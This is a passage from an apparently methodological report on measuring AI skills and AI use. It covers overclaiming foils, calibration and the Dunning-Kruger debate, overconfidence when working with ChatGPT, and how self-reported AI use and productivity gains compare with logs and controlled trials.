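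An organiser can check self-rated knowledge by asking about an invented term, and reported use by asking about an invented AI product. Foils like these cannot check answers to a question such as "how confident do you feel using AI at work?", because it has no answer that must be false for everyone. At most, the organiser can put a list with foils in the same questionnaire and see whether the confident respondents are also the ones who claim to know invented terms.

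Foils could also help with comparisons between countries, for example by showing whether national habits in answering questionnaires explain why the high-scoring German students rated themselves so low. Suppose nurses in one country claim 70% of real AI terms and 40% of invented ones, while nurses in another claim 50% and 10%. The vocabulary formula shrinks the first country's lead from 20 points to about 6. If each country is treated as a single respondent, d′ puts the second country ahead, by 1.28 to 0.78. Dunlop and colleagues mention lists with foils for religion, psychology and mathematical concepts, so the method is not limited to general knowledge. But translating a foil may make it sound more or less plausible, which would itself create a difference between countries.

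### How foils fail

An invented term may turn out to be real. This risk is greater in AI than in most subjects, because researchers constantly coin terms and some real ones, such as "grokking" and "mode collapse", sound made up. A term that has no real use when the organisers write the questionnaire may be the title of a paper by the time people answer it. Organisers should search for each invented term before the survey and again afterwards.

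Some foils are so plausible that claiming to know them is reasonable. "Globally neutral advocacy" consists of ordinary words, so people may have inferred a meaning, although the instructions told them not to. "Contextual model auditing" would be a bad foil for the same reason, since a manager who had checked how an AI tool performs on her own ward could fairly say she knew about it. Tanaka and colleagues dealt with this by choosing real diseases whose names do not indicate what they are and by offering the "can imagine" answer. A foil can also look too much like a real word. Someone who claims to know "choraline", an item in one version of the questionnaire, may have misread it as "chlorine".

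The real terms on a list also affect how often people claim to know the invented ones. In seven studies published in 2025, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that people claimed more knowledge of invented concepts when these appeared among familiar real ones. OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published the work, gives the example of "reversed index", which people were more likely to claim next to "bond" and "debt" than next to "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility". Recognising the easy terms makes people feel knowledgeable, and they extend that feeling to the invented ones. A survey that mixes invented terms with "chatbot" and "algorithm" will therefore find more overclaiming than one that mixes the same invented terms with "loss function" and "tokenisation". False-alarm rates from two surveys are comparable only if the real terms are the same.

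Respondents can also look terms up. Tanaka and colleagues handed out paper questionnaires at seminars and would not let doctors return them by post, because a search engine identifies an invented disease within seconds. Paulhus and Harms found in 2004 that their accuracy score still worked when people filled in the list at home, but a chatbot can now complete the whole list. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), a GPT model scored perfectly on an overclaiming questionnaire twice, and the researchers dropped the measure. A respondent who pastes an online survey into a chatbot could therefore appear both knowledgeable and honest. Organisers who can't supervise a survey can at least ask respondents whether they used AI tools at any point in it. Rilla and colleagues did this, and told respondents that a truthful answer would not affect their pay.

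Warning people that some items are invented is fairer to them and does little harm to the measure. Paulhus and colleagues studied 239 students, telling some that certain items did not exist and the others that certain items were very difficult. The warned students claimed less, but the more narcissistic ones still claimed more than the other warned students. A warning does not stop deliberate exaggeration, though. When the researchers asked 76 students, who all knew some items were invented, to make the best impression they could, the students overclaimed more than when they answered honestly.

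Individual scores are unreliable when a list has too few foils. If clinician A had ticked one invented term instead of two, her d′ would have been 1.52 instead of 0.93. Someone who would claim 30% of all possible invented terms has a 17% chance of claiming none out of five and a 16% chance of claiming three or more. When someone claims none, d′ can't be calculated without an adjustment, because z(0) is minus infinity. The 150-item questionnaire had a reliability of 0.89 for accuracy. By the standard formula for shortening a test, a list of 25 terms would have a reliability of about 0.57, which is too low for decisions about one person.

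Overclaiming is easier to estimate for a group than for one person, because the errors of many respondents average out, but a large sample does not make up for using only a few invented terms. Suppose 500 nurses see five invented terms, and 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 40% of them claim to know each one. The average is 14%, but it would be 8% without the last term, which may just sound like a real one. Organisers can give different nurses different terms from a larger set, as Tanaka and colleagues suggest for the diseases on their list, and should publish the rate for each term so that readers can see whether one of them accounts for the result.

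## Testing whether people know how well they perform

Foils identify people who claim to know things that do not exist, but they do not show whether someone notices mistakes in her own work. That ability matters when people use AI tools, because a caseworker will look at a chatbot's summary again if she suspects she checked it badly, but otherwise she will send it out. Researchers study the ability by giving people a test, asking how well they did and comparing their estimates with their scores. Calibration is how closely the two match.

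### Three errors with one name

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) point out that researchers use the word "overconfidence" for three errors. Overestimation means thinking you scored higher than you did. Overplacement means wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision means being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. Of the empirical studies they found, about 64% examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

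Suppose a nurse takes a ten-question test on a new AI tool and gets six right. A researcher would measure each error with a different question:

| Error | Question | Nurse's answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | How many did you get right? | 8 | She got 6, so she overestimates by 2 |
| Overplacement | What share of your colleagues did you beat? | 70% | She beat 40%, so she overplaces herself by 30 points |
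| Overprecision | What range are you 90% sure contains your score? | 7 to 9 | One miss proves little, but if only half of all nurses' ranges contain their scores, the nurses are too sure |

When researchers ask people to estimate facts such as the length of the Nile by giving a range they are 90% sure is right, fewer than half of the ranges contain the correct answer.

Researchers can also ask for a confidence rating after every answer. Here are the nurse's ratings:

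| Confidence | Questions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The nurse's mean confidence is (4 × 90 + 4 × 70 + 2 × 50) / 10, or 74%. She got 60% right, so her confidence is 14 points too high. That could easily be bad luck, because someone whose ratings were exactly right would still get six or fewer correct about a quarter of the time. Ten questions each are enough to estimate the calibration of a few hundred nurses as a group, but not that of a single nurse.

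This method can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure that each answer is right also expects too high a score, so the 14 points could reflect either error or both. Moore and Healy found that about 74% of studies of overestimation used this method, and they recommend asking about a set of questions as a whole to reduce the problem.

Whether people look overconfident also depends on how hard the test is. On hard tests, people tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others. On easy tests, they underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. In one study that used a hard quiz on the plants of the Amazon, students put their chance of beating a fellow student at 6% on average, though the true average must be about 50%.

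Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores 2. Each person senses that it went badly but knows this feeling could be wrong. She might lower her estimate of her own score 60% of the way, to 3.2, and her estimate of everyone else's 30% of the way, to 4.1. She then overestimates her score by 1.2 and wrongly concludes that she did worse than the others. If everyone scores 9 instead, the same rule gives 7.4 for herself and 6.2 for the others, so she underestimates her score and wrongly concludes that she did better than the others.

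A test organiser could make the same staff look overconfident or modest by changing the questions. A claim that "staff overestimate their AI skills" therefore means little without the average test score.

A hard quiz also lowers the general self-ratings that people give afterwards. In *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings*, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023) gave 67 young adults a quiz on which they got 25% right, about what guessing would produce. Their average rating of their own knowledge fell from 4.74 to 3.96 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had told them, falsely, that half the population could answer the questions, but ratings also fell in a second experiment without that claim. Two readiness surveys are therefore not comparable if one asks for a self-rating before a quiz and the other asks for it afterwards.

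### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The best-known claim about calibration, that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most, comes from a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and David Dunning. They gave students a 20-question logic test. According to PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023), the lowest-scoring quarter averaged 10 correct answers and the highest-scoring quarter 17, but both groups thought they had about 14.

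The mistakes look much larger when students estimate their rank instead of their raw score. Students in the bottom quarter thought they had done better than 62% of the others, but on average they had done better than 12.5%. That is an error of 49.5 points, compared with 20 points when PsyPost converts the raw-score error to a percentage. Students in the top quarter thought they had done better than 68%, about 20 points too low.

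Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same knowledge to judge an answer as to produce it, so those who lack it make mistakes and also fail to notice them. For example, a civil servant who doesn't know that chatbots sometimes invent references is unlikely to spot an invented one in her briefing. If they are right, teaching should improve self-judgement as well as performance, and *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* reports that short training in logical reasoning helped students recognise the limits of their ability.

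Ehrlinger and colleagues, a team that included Kruger and Dunning, found the pattern outside the laboratory, among debate teams at a college tournament and hunters who took a quiz on firearms just before the hunting season. It persisted when they promised participants up to $100 for judging their performance accurately, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* lists several studies that found it in medicine.

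The objection is that the chart would look much the same even if skilled and unskilled people judged themselves equally well, or equally badly. One reason is regression to the mean, which happens because extreme results are partly luck. Suppose two clerks would each get 12 of 20 questions right on an average day, and both estimate 12. One has a bad day and scores 10, and the other has a good day and scores 14. The first looks like a weak performer who overestimates herself, and the second looks like a strong performer who underestimates herself, although both know their ability exactly.

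The other reason is general optimism. Suppose a computer ignored the students' answers and gave each of them a random percentile rank, with an average of 65. The bottom quarter would be ranked 52.5 points too high on average, and the top quarter 22.5 points too low. The figures in the real study were 49.5 and 19.5. The NESS (2021), a science blog, also notes that random data can reproduce the study's chart.

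That comparison undermines Kruger and Dunning's claim that unskilled people have less insight into their performance than skilled people. It gives no reason to trust self-ratings, because people would guess at random if they had no idea how well they had done.

#### Tests that avoid the artefact

The most effective way to remove the effect of luck is to rank people with one set of questions and measure their errors with another. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, did this with 151 university students and graduates, who solved 48 visual puzzles to establish their skill, then 90 more, rating their confidence after each.

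The researchers used the confidence ratings to separate self-judgement from skill at the puzzles. The previous section used d′ to measure how well people tell real terms from invented ones, and it can also measure how well a person tells right solutions from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would explain her confidence ratings if she were using all the information behind her answers. If meta-d′ is close to d′, her confidence reflects nearly everything she knows. If it is much lower, she often knows more than her confidence reflects. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ measures the quality of her self-judgement.

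That ratio was unrelated to skill. Poor performers were also less confident than good performers, as they should have been. The familiar pattern still appeared, but differences in puzzle scores caused almost all of it. This is strong evidence that weak performers are not especially blind to their mistakes on tasks like the original logic test. However, everyone in the sample had been to university, so it included few very weak performers.

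Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski used a different approach in 2020, which Hiller (2023) describes and criticises in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*. If unskilled people have less insight into their ability, their self-ratings should be more scattered than other people's. The researchers fitted a line that predicted self-rated intelligence from intelligence test scores, then checked whether people with low scores were further from the line in either direction. Among 929 people, the correlation between test score and distance from the line was -0.05, close to zero. The relation between test scores and self-ratings was also straight, whereas a curve would have suggested that insight changes with ability.

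Hiller objects to how the researchers converted participants' answers into IQ scores. Participants marked one of 25 boxes to show how intelligent they were compared with others, and the researchers assigned the boxes scores from 40 to 160 in equal steps. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only 1% of people exceed. Someone who ticked it more likely meant that they were above about 78% of people, which corresponds to an IQ of about 112. The conversion made errors look too large at the top and too small at the bottom, which could hide the difference the test was looking for. Hiller did not rerun the analysis and accepts that nobody knows exactly what participants meant by their ticks. The result of McIntosh and colleagues deserves more weight because it does not depend on any such conversion.

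Defenders also point to behaviour. A reply to the critics in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, cites a 2021 study in which the people worst at telling real news from fake were largely unaware of their failures and the most willing to trust and share false stories. That behaviour cannot be a product of subtracting one score from another, although people may share false stories for reasons other than poor insight.

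On either account, if staff are generally optimistic, the least skilled will overrate themselves the most, so their self-ratings in a readiness survey are the least safe to take at face value. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. Teaching the skill should help if people misjudge themselves because they lack it, but if everyone's estimates are vague and optimistic, feedback on actual results seems the better choice, and strong performers need it too.

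### Judging work done with AI

Judging your own performance is more complicated when a chatbot does some of the work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 US adults to solve 20 reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Participants had to send at least one prompt per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

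Participants scored 13.0 on average, compared with 9.5 for the 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without help in an earlier study. The chatbot alone averaged 13.7, so participants would have done slightly better by copying its answers every time. On average, they estimated their score at 16.5, which was 3.5 points too high (the paper rounds this to four) and above the highest score anyone achieved, 16.

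Participants' confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on correct answers and 77 on wrong ones. Overall confidence was about 81, while 65% of answers were correct, so confidence was 16 points too high if the ratings are read as percentages. The slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", so a rating of 80 need not mean an 80% chance of being right, but 81% of 20 problems is 16.2, close to the scores people estimated. Confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. When a correct and a wrong answer by the same person were compared, the correct one had the higher confidence only about 62% of the time, where 50% would be chance. For 36 participants, confidence was no better than chance.

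They also overestimated how they ranked against each other. The average participant claimed to have done better than 69% of the others, when the true average has to be around 50%.

#### Payment for accuracy

The second experiment, with 452 people, offered a bonus for accurate estimates and included a group without AI:

| Group | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
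| With AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The AI users offered a bonus still judged their performance inaccurately, and no more accurately than those in the first experiment, who had no such incentive. But the bonus was only £0.50, on top of about £6 for a session of nearly an hour, so Ehrlinger and colleagues' offer of up to $100 is better evidence that money does little to improve accuracy.

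Comparison with the group without AI makes the result less alarming than the headlines suggested. AI raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5, so people were about as overconfident with the chatbot as without it. In both groups, people's confidence was equally poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. AI improved performance without improving self-judgement. The only evidence from these experiments that AI made self-judgement worse is the first experiment's comparison with the earlier study, where AI users had about twice the bias.

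People overestimated how much the AI had helped. In the first experiment, they thought they would have scored 11.6 without it, which implies a gain of 4.9 points. The actual gain over the earlier study was 3.5 points. Software developers have made similar errors about how much time AI saves them (see the next section).

According to the researchers' statistical model, AI use removed the Dunning-Kruger pattern. The model estimates how optimistic people are and how weakly their estimates follow their skill. Without AI, estimates followed skill too weakly, so weak performers overestimated most. With AI, everyone was similarly overoptimistic. Many critics would regard optimism and estimates that follow skill weakly as an alternative to Kruger and Dunning's explanation, so the model can't settle their dispute. Scores with AI also varied little, so there was little difference in skill for estimates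 to follow. In the first experiment, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, probably because most of them were passing on answers from the same chatbot, and 145 participants said they had relied on it heavily.

#### AI literacy and self-judgement

The most widely repeated result was that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. Participants rated their own literacy in a 31-item questionnaire about their technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. Fernandes and colleagues list this self-rating as a limitation.

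Only self-reported technical understanding was consistently related to overestimation, with correlations of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. The correlations for practical use were 0.05 and 0.09, which were not significant. In about 57% of randomly chosen pairs of participants, the one who claimed more technical understanding also overestimated their score by more. Claimed technical understanding had almost no correlation with the score itself (-0.06 and -0.04).

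Hudson, in *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, summarized this as "AI-literate users were actually the most overconfident". The study found that people who rate their understanding of AI highly also tend to rate their results with AI highly, but don't get better results. It did not measure what anyone knew about AI, so it cannot show that knowledge makes people overconfident.

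Aalto University's own summary, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, attributes the overestimation partly to shallow use, since most people rarely sent more than one prompt per question. The chat records from the first experiment contain 11,944 prompts, about 2.4 per question, so a minority must have sent many more. The experiments did not test whether longer conversations make people better judges of their results.

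These results come from one kind of puzzle and one 2024 model. Current models would probably solve nearly all of the problems, so an estimate of 17 out of 20 might be too low. An employer can't assume that staff who overestimated their scores by four points with the 2024 model would do the same with a newer one.

### Canadian adults judging a skills test

Online volunteers may judge themselves differently from the rest of the population, so a national sample is useful even if it doesn't involve AI. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) is mainly about AI agents that simulate citizens' reactions to policy, but an appendix analyses answers from 10,455 real Canadian adults who took the OECD's international test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving. After the test, these adults estimated what share of the questions they had got right, choosing one of five bands from "20%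 or less" to "81–100%".

Das, Leduc and Guha reject measuring overconfidence by subtracting each person's measured skill from her self-estimate, because of regression to the mean. Anyone whose skill is measured too low looks more overconfident, and anyone whose skill is measured too high looks more modest. A comparison of weak and strong performers would then find a difference in overconfidence even if there was none. The public data also don't include how many questions each person got right, so the actual share of correct answers wasn't available to subtract.

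Instead, they used a statistical model to predict which band people at each level of skill would choose, and classed the tenth of adults who placed themselves furthest above the prediction as overconfident. They based the prediction on skill alone, because including education would have compared graduates only with other graduates and hidden any tendency of graduates to overrate themselves.

Most people rated themselves favourably, with 69% choosing one of the top two bands. More skilled people tended to choose higher bands, but people of similar skill often chose different ones, and the researchers call the relation loose. Their model treats each person's impression of how the test went as part skill and part random variation. With the published coefficient of 1.38, skill accounts for 1.38² / (1.38² + π²/3), or about 37%, of the variation in these impressions. This is equivalent to a correlation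 of about 0.6, which is fairly strong compared with 0.29 in other fields. However, people were judging a test they had just finished, and the sample ranged from weak readers to graduates, and both should raise the correlation.

The researchers also estimated who was most likely to be in the overconfident tenth:

| Group | Share classed as overconfident |
|---|---|
| All adults | 10.2% |
| Men aged 25–34 with a bachelor's degree | 14.6% |
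| Men aged 55 and over with a bachelor's degree | 14.5% |
| Women aged 25–34 with a bachelor's degree | 9.7% |
| Women aged 55 and over with lower secondary schooling or less | 5.3% |

The researchers chose the cut-off to produce a figure of about one in ten, so the 10.2% in the first row is not a finding. The analysis shows which groups rated themselves higher than others with the same skill, but not how many Canadians overestimated their results. It also cannot show whether men overestimated themselves or women underestimated themselves, because either could produce the same table.

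Overconfidence varied more with reported effort than with gender or education. Among adults who said they had made the least effort, 4.3% were in the overconfident group, compared with 15.6% of those who said they had made the most. The researchers suspect that people take hard work as a sign of success. Staff who spend an afternoon refining a chatbot's draft could make the same mistake.

Das, Leduc and Guha suggest adding lessons on checking AI output for confident, well-qualified adults, who are unlikely to sign up for a beginners' course. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the test did not measure whether people use AI or check its answers. Adults in occupations more exposed to AI also did not rate themselves significantly higher or lower than other adults. Which groups are overconfident can also depend on the subject. An earlier study of older Canadians'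 financial knowledge found that the overconfident were typically older men with a high school education or less, almost the reverse of the pattern here. A ministry that wants to know which of its staff overrate their AI skills would have to test them on tasks that use AI.

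## Checking reported AI use and productivity gains against records

People who misjudge their test scores may also misjudge how often they use AI and how much time it saves them. These claims are easier to check than confidence, because researchers can look at chatbot and browser histories and time people as they do a task. But records have gaps, so when a survey answer and a log differ, either could be wrong.

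### How often people use AI, and for what

Emily McKinley and three colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 university students and 455 members of the public. Dolan (2025), in *Most people rarely use AI*, reports that AI sites accounted for 1% of the students' page visits and 0.44% of the public's. Among the members of the public, self-reported AI use correlated moderately with the browsing records. Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 moderate. At that level, the person who reported more use in a random pair would be the heavier user roughly 60% to 67% of the time.

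Some of the mismatch probably comes from gaps in the records. The histories came only from Chrome and left out phone apps, so someone who used ChatGPT only through the phone app would look like a non-user even if she reported her use accurately.

ChatGPT users can download their own conversation history, which avoids some of these gaps. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared 24 people's survey answers with 24 donated histories. The amounts of use were roughly similar. Time per session was close, and people reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories showed. The answers and histories differed much more on how people used ChatGPT. The share of people whose typical prompt was a short paragraph was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the histories, where one-line prompts were far more common.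 The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, against two in the survey. Voncken did not link each person's answers to their history, so individual errors could have cancelled out in the group figures.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's answers about their AI use with their usage histories. Only 12 of 52 people correctly named their most frequent use. When subjective personal questions were frequent in the history, people ranked them low or left them out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses.

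Students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) were more accurate about whether they had used AI at all. Researchers gave some of them ChatGPT accounts, and the students' reports of overall use nearly matched the account records. But the students reported drafting text (17%) and editing it (14%) less often than the logs showed. Surveys are therefore better evidence of whether staff use AI than of what they use it for.

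The wording of a question can change whether people overestimate or underestimate their use. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' answers with their own usage data. About 40% misjudged their time on the app by a wide margin, and almost all of them overestimated it. About 26% misjudged how often they opened it, and two-thirds of them underestimated. A survey that asks staff how many hours they use AI may err in the opposite direction from one that asks how often they use it.

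People also underestimate how often they will use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people in total. In one, some participants looked at short tasks and chose whether they would rather do each alone or with AI, while others did the tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of the tasks, but the second group used it for 47%. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. Some participants asked the chatbot for the sum of 27 and 56.

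The two groups contained different people, so the experiment shows that the average prediction was too low but can't show whether any particular person was wrong. Having a chatbot on the screen may also have encouraged people to use it. Even so, an employer should be wary of survey answers about which tasks staff would do with AI, especially small tasks.

### Reasons to hide or exaggerate AI use

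Some people know how much they use AI but don't want to admit it. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The two figures should be close if everyone is honest and well informed, because the students and their peers belong to the same population. The researchers attribute the gap to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

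The gap could mean that students under-report their own use, overestimate their peers', or both, as KQED points out. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*, the researchers then asked other students to explain the result, and most cited shame and a fear of seeming unable to do the work. That makes under-reporting plausible, but these students were giving opinions about a statistic, not saying that they had under-reported their own use.

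Concealment may also help explain why the ChatGPT histories that Prolific workers donated to Sehgal and colleagues pointed to more AI use than workers admitted when asked. Promising anonymity may not be enough to get honest answers. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on many sensitive topics, that techniques for encouraging honesty sometimes confuse respondents or make the subject seem more sensitive.

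In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that employees might over-report AI use where employers want them to use it, and Imas agreed that context matters. So a hospital that has just bought an expensive AI tool should expect some staff to exaggerate their use of it, and a university that punishes AI-written essays should expect some students to deny using AI. Survey estimates of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points, according to Ling and colleagues.

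### METR's studies of developers

Reported gains are harder to judge than reported use because respondents have to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. METR has studied this problem for longer than most, mainly with software developers.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Before each task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When allowed AI, they mostly used the Cursor code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

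The developers forecast that AI would cut task time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Economists and machine learning experts, who forecast savings of 39% and 38%, were further off than the developers.

The completion times were also self-reported, so they were not a fully independent check on the developers' opinions. But a developer who has just finished a task can more easily say how long it took than how long it would have taken another way. The developers usually recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of the recordings by hand to see how the developers had spent their time. The researchers found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and evidence against six, and the other ten remained unclear.

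#### The trial that developers avoided

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers relied on AI agents, programs that can write and test code with little supervision. A growing number didn't want to do half of their work without them, and some refused to take part. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of those who did take part withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

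The ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by then and that the trial's figures are probably too low.

Withholding tasks from a trial can make AI's time savings look smaller than they are. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI would halve the time for 40 of them and make no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20 hours, or 20%. If she withholds 30 of the hours that AI would help with, the trial covers 70 hours and records a saving of 5 hours, or about 7%. The people and tasks that benefit most from AI are the most likely to be missing from such a trial.

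TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that difference is real, developers had some idea which tasks AI would help with, even though their estimates of the total gain were unreliable.

METR has since tried a design that gives nobody a reason to refuse, because every participant uses AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave each person eight hours to make the same AI-training script run faster and randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-times speed-up. This method can track gains from one model to the next, but it can't show how much faster people are than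 they would be without AI.

#### Speed and value

METR surveyed a convenience sample of 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

The two answers can both be right. Someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, which is a huge gain in speed, but the dashboard may matter little to the project. Speed-ups also apply to only part of a job. METR (2026) uses a formula for a researcher's overall gain, U, when AI speeds up only the coding:

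U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ is how easily extra code can replace other work. Suppose she spent half her time coding and now codes three times as fast. If extra code is useless unless the other work keeps pace (σ = 0), she produces 1.5 times as much overall. If code can replace other work fairly easily (σ = 2), she produces twice as much. So when researchers report in a survey that they code three times faster, a government should not plan for three times the output.

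Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and expected that to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's trial was running in March 2025, and AI was slowing down the developers in it. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with gains that people recall a year later.

METR looked closely at the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. It did not similarly check people who reported small gains, so it could not have found underestimates.

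Surveys can be more useful when combined with other evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining model performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

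### Why a standard discount does not work

People can also underestimate what AI does for them. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, freelance developers wrote a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%, as Lobentanzer (2026) reports in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. Lobentanzer attributes the difference from METR's early trial to the tasks, since the web server was small and self-contained, whereas METR's developers worked on large projects they already knew well.

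Experiments by Yu and colleagues found that people can overestimate AI's time savings even on simple tasks, so complexity alone doesn't determine whether they overestimate or underestimate the gains. On tasks that took a minute or two, participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5. On the easier versions, people with AI were 10 seconds slower, partly because writing a prompt takes time. Participants who had just done two tasks with AI judged its speed less accurately than those who had worked alone, and they used it more on the next tasks (44.5% against 27.7%).

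An official might decide to halve every reported gain to be safe. The table applies that rule to the three studies.

| Study | Estimated gain | Measured gain | Estimate after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, developers on their own projects | 20% less time | 19% more time | 10% less time |
| Copilot trial, freelancers on one small task | 35% faster | 56% faster | 17.5% faster |
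| Yu and colleagues, short everyday tasks | 56% less time | 8% less time | 28% less time |

Halving the three estimates leaves the first with the wrong sign, makes the error in the second larger and leaves the third more than three times too high. No other single percentage adjustment would do much better, because the first estimate has to change sign, the second has to go up and the third has to come down.

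Overestimates seem to be more common than underestimates. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found that positive effects were more frequent in studies of developers' perceptions than in objective or statistically tested results. METR also notes that surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, although the surveys are mostly more recent and cover better AI tools. Without records, it is reasonable to suspect that a reported gain is too high, but not to estimate by how much.

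Discounting self-reported gains also doesn't show who benefits. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but they were no more likely than the others to have saved time according to the measured data. Scribes did save time on average, about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for every 10-percentage-point increase in use. A hospital that renewed licences only for doctors who said the tool had helped would do little better than choosing at random.

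### What the records leave out

An employer's logs usually cover only the tools it provides. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), 116 students and employees had used both their university's chatbot and ChatGPT. Of these, 47% used ChatGPT at least several times a week, but the most common answer for the university's chatbot was several times a month. Logs from the university's system would therefore make many frequent AI users look like occasional ones. *Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025) acknowledges the same limit for a set of AI study tools provided to engineering students.

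Tracking people's own devices can miss other kinds of use. Pew Research Center (2025) used software installed on participants' personal devices to study their web browsing, and notes that it may have missed their work computers and did not cover apps outside the browser. A civil servant who uses one chatbot on an office laptop and another on her phone could look like a light user in either kind of record.

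Logs may also miss some users when several people share one account. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web* (2025) studied a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone, where 77.4% of respondents said they consulted it for information about teaching, a higher figure than the logs showed. The gap need not reflect exaggeration, because 40% of respondents had lent their phones to other teachers so that they could use the chatbot. A teacher who borrowed a phone could truthfully report using the chatbot without appearing in the logs.

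Records of output can leave out quality, and more code need not mean more finished products. Lobentanzer cites field experiments in which developers with Copilot completed 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests (proposed code changes) a week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. Those counts do not measure code quality, and a separate analysis flagged security issues in 32.8% of the Python snippets that Copilot generated. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

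Time records can mislead in similar ways. In one study of an AI scribe, 99 clinicians spent 4.5 minutes per patient on documentation instead of 5.3, but they spent more time on records after hours. A hospital that measured only documentation time per patient would overstate the saving, because some of the work had moved to after hours. Some of the developers METR studied had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Others said the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

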